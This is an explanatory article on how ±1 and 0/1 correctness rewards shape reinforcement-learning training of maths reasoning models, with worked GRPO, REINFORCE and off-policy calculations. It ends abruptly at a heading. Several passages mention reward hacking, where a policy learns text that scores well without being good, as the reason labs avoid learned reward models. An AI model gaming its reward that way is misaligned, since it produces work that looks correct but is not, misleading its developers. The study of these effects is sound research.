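# Plus-or-minus correctness rewards in maths reinforcement learning: effects on reasoning models and how they fail

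## How a model is trained on right-or-wrong maths answers

Reasoning models are large language models that write out their working at length before answering. Many learn to do this through reinforcement learning on maths problems. The model attempts a problem several times, a program compares each final answer with an answer key, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) because a program computes the score, so nobody has to judge the quality of the solution. The ±1 reward is +1 if the program accepts the final answer and −1 if it does not. The 0/1 reward uses 1 and 0 instead.

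Neither score depends on the working, so a badly reasoned solution that reaches the right number gets the same score as an elegant one. Several steps of arithmetic determine how the checking program's score changes the model's weights, and these are easiest to see on a single problem.

### One problem, one training step

The appendix of *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system from ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua University, gives this example problem. Real numbers x and y satisfy x² + y² − 22x − 16y + 113 = 0, and the smallest possible x has the form k − m√n, where k, m and n are integers. The task is to find k + m + n. The reference answer is 19.

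A training step starts with a prompt containing the problem and some instructions on layout. DeepSeek-AI instructed R1-Zero, the first of the two models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another, but gave no advice on method. The model then continues the prompt one token at a time, where a token is a word, a fragment of a word or a symbol. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software samples one. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete solutions, and in this role it is called the policy. One complete sampled solution is called a rollout.

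The trainer samples a group of G rollouts for the same problem. G is often 16. R1-Zero, DAPO and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) use this size, as does *ToRL* (2025), whose models can run code while they reason. *Falcon-H1R* (2026), which trains a 7-billion-parameter model, tried 4, 8, 16 and 32. Going from 4 to 16 improved results, but 32 mostly added generation time.

A checker, which papers usually call a verifier, then grades the rollout. *Learning to Correct* (2026) describes a typical checker that extracts the final boxed expression from the rollout, normalises it, and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference. Normalising removes differences of notation, so that 1/2 and 0.5 can count as the same answer. Falcon-H1R first runs a fast comparison of strings and symbolic expressions, then rechecks any answer that fails with Math-Verify, an open-source library. Other checkers execute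 the response, for example by running a program against unit tests, and some are language models that compare the response with a reference. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) uses a similar classification. All of these checkers sometimes accept a wrong answer or reject a right one.

Suppose four of the sixteen rollouts end in 19, the correct answer, and twelve end in something else. Under the ±1 reward, four rollouts score +1 and twelve score −1. The best estimate of the solve rate p, the probability that one rollout on this problem is right, is then 4/16, or 0.25.

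These scores do not enter the update as they stand. The trainer first subtracts a baseline, an estimate of what the model normally scores on the problem, so that each rollout counts as good or bad by comparison. What remains, after any rescaling, is the advantage: the signed weight with which the update will make that rollout more or less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), DeepSeek's algorithm and the starting point for DAPO, takes both the baseline and the scale from the group itself:

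$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Here r_i is the score of rollout i, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's G scores. In the example, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Scoring wrong answers 0 instead of −1 would produce the same advantages. The advantage of a correct rollout is three times as large in magnitude as that of a wrong one, but there are three times as many wrong rollouts, so the advantages sum to zero. If all sixteen rollouts had earned the same score, every advantage would be zero, which is why DAPO discards such groups and samples replacements.

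A policy-gradient method then computes how to change the network's weights to make a rollout's tokens more probable. It moves the weights in that direction in proportion to the advantage, or in the opposite direction if the advantage is negative.

GRPO simplifies an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which gets its baseline from a second network. This network, called the value model, learns to predict the final reward from a partial solution. DeepSeek's researchers objected that the value model is usually about as large as the policy, and that the final reward is nearly impossible to predict this way because a long solution may revise or contradict its own beginning. In *DeepSeek-R1* they compared the two algorithms on a standard set of maths problems. PPO with one parameter at its usual value did considerably worse than GRPO, but it nearly matched GRPO once they tuned that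 parameter. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research*, thinks people overstate the importance of this choice. He groups GRPO with other closely related policy-gradient methods and argues that decisions about batching and infrastructure often matter more than the small differences between the algorithms.

GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, which limits how far a single batch of rollouts can move the model. Trainers take several gradient steps on each batch (DAPO takes sixteen), and each step moves the model further from the version that generated the rollouts. So for each token the algorithm tracks the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Once that ratio passes 1.2 for a token whose probability is being raised, or 0.8 for one whose probability is being lowered, the token stops contributing to the update. The upper limit restricts rare tokens more than common ones. A token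 with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, whereas a token at 0.9 would reach the limit only at 1.08, which is impossible for a probability. *DAPO* therefore raises the upper limit to 1.28. DeepSeek set it at 11 in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1.

The DAPO team was concerned about entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. In the team's first runs, entropy fell quickly, and the rollouts in some groups were nearly identical. A model in that state has stopped trying alternatives, so there is little to compare within a group.

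Many recipes also include a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from that of a reference copy of the model, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a KL coefficient of only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps. The DAPO and Falcon-H1R teams dropped the penalty, as did *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), an early open replication of R1-Zero. *DAPO* argues that a model learning to write long solutions has to move far from where it began. Interconnects agrees for base models, which have only been pre-trained, but leaves open the possibility that the penalty helps when training starts from a model that already follows instructions.

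R1-Zero went through 10,400 of these steps, with 32 problems in each. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US maths competition with integer answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This accuracy is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled solution is right, while pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions is right. Pass@1 can rise without a matching rise in pass@k, because a model can become more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally without solving any new ones.

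### The ±1 rule in DAPO

*DAPO* states its reward as follows, where ŷ is the answer extracted from the rollout and y is the reference:

$$R = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } \hat{y} \text{ is equivalent to } y \\ -1 & \text{in every other case} \end{cases}$$

The second line covers wrong numbers, missing answers and rollouts that ran out of space before reaching an answer. Very long rollouts also incur a separate length penalty.

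The team argues briefly for this rule over a reward model, a network that learns to predict which responses people prefer and scores a solution without an answer key. Such models usually suffer from reward hacking, the team writes, meaning that the policy learns to produce text that scores well without being good. DeepSeek's researchers gave the same reason for avoiding learned reward models on reasoning tasks, and added that retraining them takes extra resources. They did use preference-based rewards for general conversation in R1's second reinforcement learning stage, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because they found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

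A fixed rule can only grade answers it can read. Competition answers come as fractions, roots, formulas and intervals, and the parser can misread any of these formats. To avoid this problem, the DAPO team collected questions from the web and official competition sites, then had a language model rewrite each one so that its answer was an integer. The model identified the format of the original answer, restated the problem, solved the restated problem, and gave the integer. The resulting dataset, DAPO-Math-17K, has about 17,000 problems.

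The circle problem above, the team's own illustration of the method, contains a mistake, and it shows that an answer can be easy to compare but still be an imperfect record of whether the mathematics was right. The appendix gives the original answer as 11 − 2√6, which leads to 11 + 2 + 6 = 19. But completing the square turns the equation into (x − 11)² + (y − 8)² = 72, so the smallest x is 11 − √72, or 11 − 6√2. Since 11 + 6 + 2 is also 19, a model will score +1 whether it reaches the correct simplified expression or the misprinted one. A model that leaves the root as √72 also has the right x in the stated form, because the question doesn't require a simplified root, but it will add 11 + 1 + 72, answer 84, and score −1. One example is little evidence about the quality of 17,000 problems, and the team reports that most of the rewrites were satisfactory.

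Other work supports the general idea. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared models trained with rule-based checkers and with language-model checkers. A strong language-model checker mattered a great deal when the training answers were hard to verify, but much less on a dataset full of numerical competition answers. ByteDance's next reasoning model, *Seed-Thinking-v1.5* (2025), uses a language model as its checker, yet its developers still converted answers to integers where they could. They also turned multiple-choice questions into open ones so that guesses would rarely be correct. The Falcon-H1R team removed problems that their checker could not grade reliably. These choices narrow the range of mathematics a model trains on. DeepSeek's 26,000 maths problems, for instance, include no proofs, because a program cannot easily tell whether a proof is correct.

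With the ±1 rule, the integer dataset and several changes to GRPO, DAPO raised the AIME 2024 score of Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba, from near 0% to 50%. Plain GRPO reached 30% in the same setting. The team added its changes one at a time and published the score after each, but none of those comparisons replaced −1 with 0, so the result is evidence for the whole recipe and not for the choice of −1. Lambert's rule of thumb for papers of this kind is that tuning or some other confounder probably explains most of the gain unless a method beats its baseline by about a factor of two, and DAPO beat plain GRPO by a factor of about 1.7.

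### One number for thousands of tokens

Researchers often describe this kind of reward as sparse. DAPO allows each rollout up to 20,480 tokens, so a group of sixteen can contain up to 327,680 tokens. The checker marks each rollout right or wrong, which gives at most sixteen bits of information for the whole group. Ordinary pre-training provides a much denser training signal, since every token of the training text is a prediction target.

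GRPO handles the shortage by giving every token in a rollout the same advantage. Suppose one of the twelve failed rollouts completes the square correctly, finds the radius, and then gets the final addition wrong. Each of its tokens gets −0.58, including the correct algebra. Learning can still succeed because these errors in assigning credit tend to average out over many rollouts. Steps that appear more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones become more likely overall, while incidental phrases are reinforced in some rollouts and discouraged in others. This averaging takes many samples. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts each, which is more than five million solutions.

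*JudgeRLVR* (2026) calls the final-answer reward a "sparse binary correctness signal", and the Seed-Thinking-v1.5 team lists sparsity among the main difficulties of training on long solutions. The usual defence, which *DARL* (2026) also gives, is that the reward is sparse but accurate. How far it can be trusted depends on the checker and on whether a correct final answer is what the trainer wants.

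### Published reward values

*ReSyn* (2026) describes the standard form of RLVR, in which a solution earns 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 otherwise, sometimes with an extra reward for format. Rewards vary more in practice. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replications, lists the components of each project's reward. The most common combination is accuracy plus format, but Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL-Zero used accuracy alone, and Light-R1 combined accuracy with length.

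Some early projects varied the penalty with the type of error. *LIMR* (2025), a study of how little training data suffices, penalised a wrong answer in the right format less than a badly formatted one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a more elaborate scheme from another reproduction of R1, with one reward for format and a second for the answer. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) used a simpler reward, training ten open base models on correctness alone. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026), which trains models on images as well as text, gives 90% of the weight to accuracy and 10% to format, and counts accuracy only if the format is fully valid.

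The table gives the values for maths problems, or for all problems if a recipe does not distinguish maths from other types. A dash marks a case that the stated rule does not treat separately.

| Recipe | Correct | Wrong but readable | Unreadable or badly formatted | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1, plus a length penalty of up to −1 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 1 | 0 | 0; separate format reward, size not given | — |
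| *Seed-Thinking-v1.5* | "YES" | "NO" | — | — |
| *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *SimpleRL-Zoo* | +1 | 0 | — | — |
| *ToRL* | +1 | −1 | — | — |
| *LIMR* | +1 | −0.5 | −1 | — |
| R1 reproduction in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* | +2 | −1.5 | −2; separate format reward of ±1 | — |
| *Falcon-H1R* | pass | fail | penalty, size not given | — |
| *M3OPD-Reasoner* | 1 | 0.1 | 0 or 0.05 | 0 if the reasoning never closes |

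The main disagreement among these recipes is over whether to reward format. DeepSeek gave format the same weight as accuracy so that the reasoning would sit in a clearly marked block. The Open-Reasoner-Zero team found that a well-designed prompt was enough, because the base model learned the layout early in training from the correctness reward alone. They add that more complicated rewards could leave room for reward hacking. The SimpleRL-Zoo team reported that format rewards can do harm, because weak base models struggle with the layout at first and penalising them for it may hinder their exploration of solutions. By contrast, the *Aryabhata 2* (2026) team, whose model is for students of science and mathematics, began by rewarding accuracy alone and found that the model often stopped at a correct answer with hardly any explanation. They then multiplied the accuracy score by a term for the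 length and proportions of the final answer.

Some papers from 2026 still use explicit penalties of −1, including outside mathematics. *FARCA* (2026), which rewards factual support for the reasoning, scores the answer and the format separately, each at +1 or −1. *Mental-R1* (2026) scores answers in mental health assessment at +1 or −1.

Commercial developers have disclosed much less. The DAPO team complained in March 2025 that the essential recipe was missing from the reports on OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek's R1, xAI's Grok 3, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5. Including Kimi k1.5 seems harsh, since Lambert considers its report more detailed than DeepSeek's. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* now states its 1-or-0 reward rule for mathematics. ByteDance disclosed little more in its own *Seed-Thinking-v1.5* report, a month after DAPO. The report repeats the complaint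 about other laboratories and describes a checker that returns "YES" or "NO", but does not give the numerical reward for either result. Half of the recipes in the table were developed wholly or mainly on Alibaba's open Qwen models, at sizes up to 32 billion parameters, and it is unclear how closely the rewards behind the large commercial systems resemble them.

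## When scoring a wrong answer −1 instead of 0 changes training

Switching from the 0/1 reward to the ±1 reward changes a rollout's score from r to 2r − 1. As already noted, this leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, and it has little effect in several other common set-ups. It matters when the training rule contains something that does not scale and shift with the reward, such as a fixed baseline or a length penalty, or when the rollouts come from an older version of the model.

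### What happens to the factor of 2 and the −1

Suppose a group's 0/1 scores have mean m and standard deviation s. Under the ±1 reward the mean becomes 2m − 1. The standard deviation becomes 2s, because subtracting a constant does not change the spread. The GRPO advantage is then

$$\frac{(2r_i - 1) - (2m - 1)}{2s} = \frac{2(r_i - m)}{2s} = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

which is the advantage under the 0/1 reward. Code usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so in practice the two can differ by a negligible amount.

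Some algorithms subtract a mean score but don't divide by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, subtracts the group mean, while RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) subtracts the mean of the other rollouts in the group. Changing the scores from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 doubles each score and then subtracts 1. Subtracting the mean cancels the −1 but not the doubling, so every advantage doubles. The table gives the weight on each rollout for a group of eight with two correct.

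| Rule | Correct, 0/1 | Wrong, 0/1 | Correct, ±1 | Wrong, ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Subtract the group mean (Dr. GRPO) | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.50 | −0.50 |
| Subtract the mean of the other seven (RLOO) | +0.86 | −0.29 | +1.71 | −0.57 |
| Subtract the group mean, divide by the standard deviation (GRPO) | +1.73 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

With plain gradient ascent, doubling the advantages moves the weights twice as far, just as doubling the learning rate would. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) treats the overall size of the advantages as a hidden learning-rate setting. The effect is weaker under Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, because Adam divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. If every gradient is twice as large from the start, so is the divisor, and the step hardly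 changes. Doubling can still matter if the trainer caps the gradient at a fixed size, since larger gradients hit the cap more often. Anyone comparing 0 with −1 under one of these algorithms should therefore retune the learning rate before attributing any difference to the penalty.

The bottom-line case is REINFORCE, the oldest policy-gradient method, which in its plain form has no baseline and multiplies each rollout's gradient by its raw score. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to solution y, and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The expected update under the ±1 reward is

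$$\mathbb{E}[(2r-1)\nabla \log \pi(y)] = 2\,\mathbb{E}[r\,\nabla \log \pi(y)] - \mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(y)]$$

The last term is zero, because the probabilities of all possible solutions add up to 1 whatever the weights are:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(y)] = \sum_y \pi(y)\frac{\nabla \pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

A reward that is the same for every rollout therefore contributes nothing on average. The expected update keeps its direction and doubles in length.

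The two scorings agree on average even though they use different rollouts. Under the 0/1 reward, plain REINFORCE gives wrong answers a weight of zero and so ignores them, as Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026) point out in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*. Under the ±1 reward, all six wrong rollouts in the example enter the update. The agreement follows from the same identity. If ∇₊ is the average log-probability gradient over correct solutions and ∇₋ the average over wrong ones, then p∇₊ + (1 − p)∇₋ = 0, so on average, making correct solutions more likely moves the weights in the same direction as making wrong ones less likely. A sample of eight rollouts only approximates that average.

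### The same direction with different noise

A policy with one adjustable number θ and two possible solutions, one right and one wrong, shows the difference in noise. Let the right solution have probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The gradient of its log-probability is 1 − p, and that of the wrong solution is −p. A right rollout therefore contributes 1 − p to the update under either reward. A wrong rollout contributes 0 under the 0/1 reward and (−1) × (−p) = p under the ±1 reward.

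The mean contributions are p(1 − p) and 2p(1 − p), which differ by the expected factor of 2. Dividing the variance by the squared mean removes that factor and leaves a fair measure of noise:

$$\text{0/1: } \frac{1-p}{p} \qquad\qquad \pm 1\text{: } \frac{(1-2p)^2}{4p(1-p)}$$

| Solve rate p | Noise, 0/1 | Noise, ±1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.78 |

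At p = 0.1, the 0/1 reward needs about five times as many rollouts as the ±1 reward to estimate the update with the same relative precision. Above p = 0.75, the 0/1 reward is less noisy. Using the ±1 reward without a baseline is the same as subtracting a constant baseline of ½ from the 0/1 reward and doubling the result. In this small model, the ideal constant baseline is 1 − p, so the two rewards are equally noisy at p = 0.75, where the ideal is 0.25, halfway between 0 and ½.

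These figures are a poor guide to choosing a reward for a language model. At p = 0.1, the wrong solution in the example has a very small gradient because it is the only one and the policy already produces it nine times in ten. A language model can go wrong in countless ways, each improbable, so there is no similar reason for their gradients to be small. If all rollouts instead have gradients of about the same size, the noise depends on the average squared weight, which is p for the 0/1 reward and, after halving to match the means, ¼ for the ±1 reward. This reverses the pattern, making 0/1 less noisy below p = 0.25 and ±1 less noisy above it. On a hard problem, the 0/1 reward gives zero weight to the many failures, while the ±1 reward adds a full-sized, mostly uninformative gradient term for each one. Subtracting the true mean reward gives an average squared weight of p(1 − p), which is never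 worse than either. This fits Thrampoulidis and colleagues' judgement that RLOO's baseline reduces the variance of plain REINFORCE.

### Training rules that do not adjust to the new scale

A trainer who subtracts a constant baseline of 0.5 from 0/1 scores and keeps it after switching to ±1 has in effect raised the baseline to 0.75 on the old scale. With fresh rollouts, this affects only the noise and the step size. Without a baseline, a group with no correct answer produces an update if wrong answers score −1, but not if they score 0. The constant cancels on average only if every rollout counts equally. GRPO's original loss divides each rollout's contribution by its length, and if a trainer did this without a baseline, a constant −1 would push short solutions down harder than long ones.

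Formulas that divide by the mean reward can reverse the training signal when wrong answers score −1, because the mean can be negative. MaxRL, one of the methods that Decugis and colleagues compare, sets the advantage to (r − m)/m, where r is a rollout's reward and m is the mean reward for the problem. With two correct rollouts in eight and 0/1 scores, m is 0.25, so correct rollouts get +3 and wrong ones get −1. With ±1 scores, m is −0.5, so correct rollouts get −3 and wrong ones get +1. The model would learn to give wrong answers on every problem that it solves less than half the time.

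PPO's value model has to learn the new reward scale. If its output starts near 0, it initially predicts a solve rate of 0 under the 0/1 reward and one half under the ±1 reward. Early wrong answers therefore get an advantage of about 0 under 0/1 and −1 under ±1. As the value model improves, advantages under ±1 approach twice those under 0/1, a difference many implementations remove by standardising advantages over the whole batch. The value model's squared errors are also four times as large under ±1, so if it shares parameters with the policy, a value loss with the same weight has more influence on them.

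When training includes a KL penalty with coefficient β, switching from a 0/1 reward to a ±1 reward is equivalent to halving β, because it doubles the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers from 1 to 2. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) uses a standard identity for the best policy π under such a penalty: the reward minus β log(π/π_ref) is equal for every solution that the reference model π_ref can produce. Training to the optimum therefore multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(gap/β). If the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time and β = 0.5, the optimal solve rate is about 45% under the 0/1 reward and 86% under the ±1 reward.

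That example uses a heavy KL penalty. At R1-Zero's coefficient of 0.001, the optimal policy is almost perfectly accurate under either reward on any problem the reference model solves reasonably often. Standard GRPO also adds the KL term to the loss after normalising the advantages, so the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers doesn't affect the balance between the advantages and the KL term. It does if the trainer subtracts the KL term from the reward before normalising.

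The choice between −1 and 0 also matters when the reward includes other terms, even under GRPO, because GRPO normalises the total score without changing the relative sizes of its parts. For example, DAPO's length penalty can reach −1. A long correct answer that incurs almost all of this penalty scores about 0, while a short wrong answer scores −1. With 0/1 scoring and the same penalty, both would score about 0.

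If a third outcome, such as an explicit "I don't know", scores 0, it is halfway between right and wrong under the ±1 reward but scores the same as a wrong answer under the 0/1 reward.

### Rollouts from an older policy

The proof that a constant reward has no average effect assumes that the current policy produced the rollouts. Training is off-policy when another policy produced them, usually an earlier version of the same model. Some off-policy training is hard to avoid, because generating rollouts is slow and people training models want to reuse each batch or keep generating during the update.

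If the responses come from an older policy μ, adding a constant c to the reward adds c · E_μ[∇ log π(y)] to the update, which is no longer zero. This term is c times the update from supervised training on μ's responses. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) uses this decomposition to explain why lowering the baseline can help, since doing so adds a term to REINFORCE that imitates μ's responses. Scoring failures −1 with no baseline has the opposite effect. The update becomes twice the 0/1 update minus the supervised update, and the subtracted term pushes the model away from everything μ wrote, including correct solutions.

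*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) studies an update that weights each old rollout by r − V, where V is an adjustable baseline, and makes no other correction for the age of the data. Its theorem covers a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible solution. If V is below the older policy's mean reward, training converges to a policy that is at least as good as the old one and still produces a range of solutions. Once V reaches that mean, the range suddenly shrinks, usually to a single solution, which is not necessarily a good one.

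Without a baseline (V = 0), the theorem gives different results for the two rewards. The mean 0/1 reward is p, the older policy's success rate on the problem. This is above 0 on any problem the older policy ever solves, so variety does not collapse, and training converges to the older policy's correct solutions in their original proportions. The mean ±1 reward is 2p − 1, which is above 0 only when p exceeds one half. On every harder problem, scoring wrong answers −1 causes variety to collapse.

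Arnal and colleagues first checked the theorem on a bandit problem, a choice among 100 options with different average payoffs. The older policy's mean reward was about 0.54, and the number of options still in use fell to one as the baseline V crossed that value. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of 12,500 high-school competition problems, with ±1 rewards, eight rollouts per problem, and a sampling policy refreshed only every 250 steps. They set the baseline to the group mean plus an offset. Training accuracy tended to improve as the offset rose towards zero from below, but collapsed once the offset reached or exceeded zero. When they repeated the experiment with seven runs per setting, all seven collapsed at an offset of zero, while training stayed stable at −0.1. A smaller Qwen model behaved similarly.

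Since these runs used ±1 scores, the equivalent offset for 0/1 scores is −0.05. (Decugis and colleagues cite the recommended value as 0.01, which has both the wrong size and the wrong sign.)

The result shows that the choice of baseline starts to matter as rollouts get older. It does not show that GRPO's usual group-mean baseline is unsafe, because the experiment left out clipping, importance ratios and the KL penalty. It also kept sampling from the same policy for 250 steps, a long time compared with the sixteen gradient steps that DAPO takes on each batch. Cao and colleagues give a theoretical reason for setting the baseline low. In their analysis, which includes a KL penalty, shifting the baseline by a constant implements pessimism, the standard advice in reinforcement learning from fixed data to be conservative about options that the data barely covers.

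Other fixes change how much each old rollout counts. The standard correction multiplies each rollout's weight by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. For a solution of thousands of tokens, that ratio is a product of thousands of factors, and Cao and colleagues note that its variance typically grows exponentially with length. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* proposes a modified version that treats positive and negative examples differently. *ASymPO* (2026) argues that even when advantages sum to zero, either correct or wrong rollouts can dominate the loss in asynchronous training, because their log-probabilities under the current policy can be very different.

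### Positive and negative gradient mass

With so many ways of turning a score into a weight, it helps to have a common description. Decugis and colleagues, most of them at Meta, use one that applies to any rule with two possible outcomes. Let each correct rollout have weight w₊ and each wrong one −w₋. With solve rate p and failure rate q = 1 − p, the average update on a problem is

$$m_S \bar\nabla_S - m_F \bar\nabla_F, \qquad m_S = w_+\,p, \qquad m_F = w_-\,q$$

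One gradient is averaged over successes (S) and the other over failures (F). The positive gradient mass, m_S, is the total weight on correct rollouts, and the negative gradient mass, m_F, is the total weight on wrong ones. Rules can differ in the balance between the two masses, the solve rate at which the masses peak, and their overall scale. The table lists five rules and their masses on a problem with p = 0.25. The last row uses the offset Arnal and colleagues recommend, converted to the 0/1 scale.

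| Rule | Weight on a rollout | m_S | m_F | m_S and m_F at p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | (r − p)/√(pq) | √(pq) | √(pq) | 0.43 and 0.43 |
| Dr. GRPO, 0/1 scores | r − p | pq | pq | 0.19 and 0.19 |
| No baseline, 0/1 scores | r | p | 0 | 0.25 and 0 |
| No baseline, ±1 scores | 2r − 1 | p | q | 0.25 and 0.75 |
| Asymmetric REINFORCE, offset δ = −0.05 | r − (p + δ) | p(q − δ) | q(p + δ) | 0.20 and 0.15 |

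The original table wrongly gives REINFORCE without a baseline the masses p and q. Those are correct for ±1 scores, but the table's stated scores are 0 or 1. With 0/1 scores, the negative mass is zero, which agrees with Thrampoulidis and colleagues.

When the rollouts are fresh, the expected updates for every rule in the table, including the two with no baseline, point in the same direction on a given problem. Each rule's weight equals (w₊ + w₋) for a correct rollout and 0 for a wrong one, minus a constant w₋ for both that drops out on average. If the weights depend only on the true solve rate p, the expected update is (w₊ + w₋)∇p, so the rules differ only in how strongly they raise the solve rate on each problem.

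For GRPO, the multiplier is 1/√(pq). Thrampoulidis and colleagues derive the same expression by showing that, ignoring clipping and the KL term, GRPO in effect maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of p. They also show that dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO a biased estimator of the gradient of p. The normalisation therefore changes the objective by changing how much each problem counts.

The balance between m_S and m_F must then affect training through factors the expectation leaves out, such as small groups, clipping, several updates on the same batch, and old rollouts. Real training has all of these, and experiments that weight the two sides unequally do produce different models.

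### Implicit advantage symmetry

GRPO gives correct and incorrect answers equal total weight. This balance is a side effect of subtracting the group mean, which makes the advantages sum to zero. In *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this property implicit advantage symmetry and attribute two weaknesses of GRPO to it.

The first concerns solutions that the model could have written but did not happen to sample. Yu and colleagues analyse an idealised policy with one adjustable score, or logit, for each complete solution b. If C is the sum of the advantages in the group and η the learning rate, one update changes the logit by

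$$\Delta h_b = \eta\,[A_b - C\,\pi_b]$$

where A_b is 0 for any solution outside the group. Under GRPO, C = 0 and an unsampled solution gets no direct push in either direction. A correct method that the model rarely tries gains nothing from the failure of the methods that it did try.

Without a baseline, the choice between 0 and −1 changes how an update affects unsampled solutions. In the group of eight, with two right and six wrong, 0/1 scores give C = +2, which lowers the logit of every unsampled solution. Scores of ±1 give C = 2 − 6 = −4, which raises them all, so failure on a hard problem shifts the policy towards solutions it has not just tried. The push is proportional to the probability the model already gives each solution, whether that solution is right or wrong. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that in a real network, where solutions share parameters, an update also changes unsampled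 solutions indirectly, without any reward information specific to them. Scoring wrong answers −1 can therefore spread the policy out, but it provides no information about which untried solution is correct.

Their second complaint is that GRPO cannot shift weight to hard problems as the model improves and more of its problems become easy. The absolute advantages in a group of size G sum to 2G√(p(1 − p)), where p is the solve rate. This total peaks at p = 0.5 and is the same for solve rates of 0.25 and 0.75. The formula is right, but the preference for medium difficulty is mild. A group of eight rollouts with one correct still gets 66% of the maximum total weight, compared with 44% under Dr. GRPO, where the total is proportional to p(1 − p).

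Neither weakness comes from the ±1 reward, and changing the −1 to 0, or to any other number below the score for a correct answer, won't fix either one in GRPO. With only two possible rewards, GRPO's normalisation gives the same advantages whichever number is used. To treat failures differently from successes, the trainer has to change the baseline or adjust the advantages after GRPO computes them.

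## Problems on which every sampled answer is right or every one is wrong

GRPO learns from differences in score within a group. If all eight rollouts on a problem are wrong, every score equals the group mean, so the standard deviation is zero and the advantage formula becomes 0/0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations then set every advantage to zero. The same thing happens when all eight are right, whichever of the two rewards the trainer uses. In both cases, the trainer has spent compute on eight solutions that have no effect on the reward part of the update.

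A KL penalty can still change the weights. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO training on 190 MATH problems that a small Qwen model had solved in all 512 attempts or in none. The advantages vanished, and the KL penalty dominated the update.

If the rollouts are independent and each has probability p of being right, the chance of a uniform group is

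$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Solve rate p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 0.25 | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 0.8% | 0.003% |

The formula is symmetric, so a solve rate of 0.9 gives the same figures as 0.1.

Estimating the share of uniform groups from a dataset's average solve rate gives too low a figure when problems vary in difficulty. If a model always solves half of its problems and never solves the other half, its average solve rate is 50% and every group is uniform. If it instead had a 50% solve rate on every problem, almost no groups would be uniform at G = 8. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove the general result in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*. The probability of a uniform group is a convex function of the solve rate p, so by Jensen's inequality its average over problems of varying difficulty is at least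 its value at the average solve rate.

They also measured the effect on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. At the start of training with groups of two, they put 57.5% of problems at a solve rate of 0 and 22.5% at 1, with an average of 0.325. The formula predicts 56% uniform groups at that average, but they report 90%, which is probably too high. Problems at 0 and 1 account for 80 points of that figure, so the remaining fifth of the problems must produce uniform groups half the time, which requires solve rates very close to one half. Estimating each solve rate from only two rollouts would produce exactly this pattern, since the only possible estimates are 0, ½ and 1. In that case, the observed share of uniform groups was 80%, and some of the problems counted as never solved were just missed twice. Both 80% and 90% are well above the predicted 56%. In a later run with groups of four,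 69% of the 800 logged groups were uniform, compared with the 32% expected if every problem had a solve rate of 0.25.

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, found that uniform groups, in which every answer is right or every one is wrong, made up between 30% and 99% of each batch in two runs with Qwen3 base models. They attribute these groups to problems that are too hard early in training and too easy near the end. *DAPO* also reports that the share of all-correct groups keeps growing during training, and adds that a batch with fewer informative problems gives a noisier gradient. Uniform groups waste a lot of time, because generating rollouts took about half of each training step in Le and colleagues' preliminary tests.

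### The fixed advantage 2r − 1

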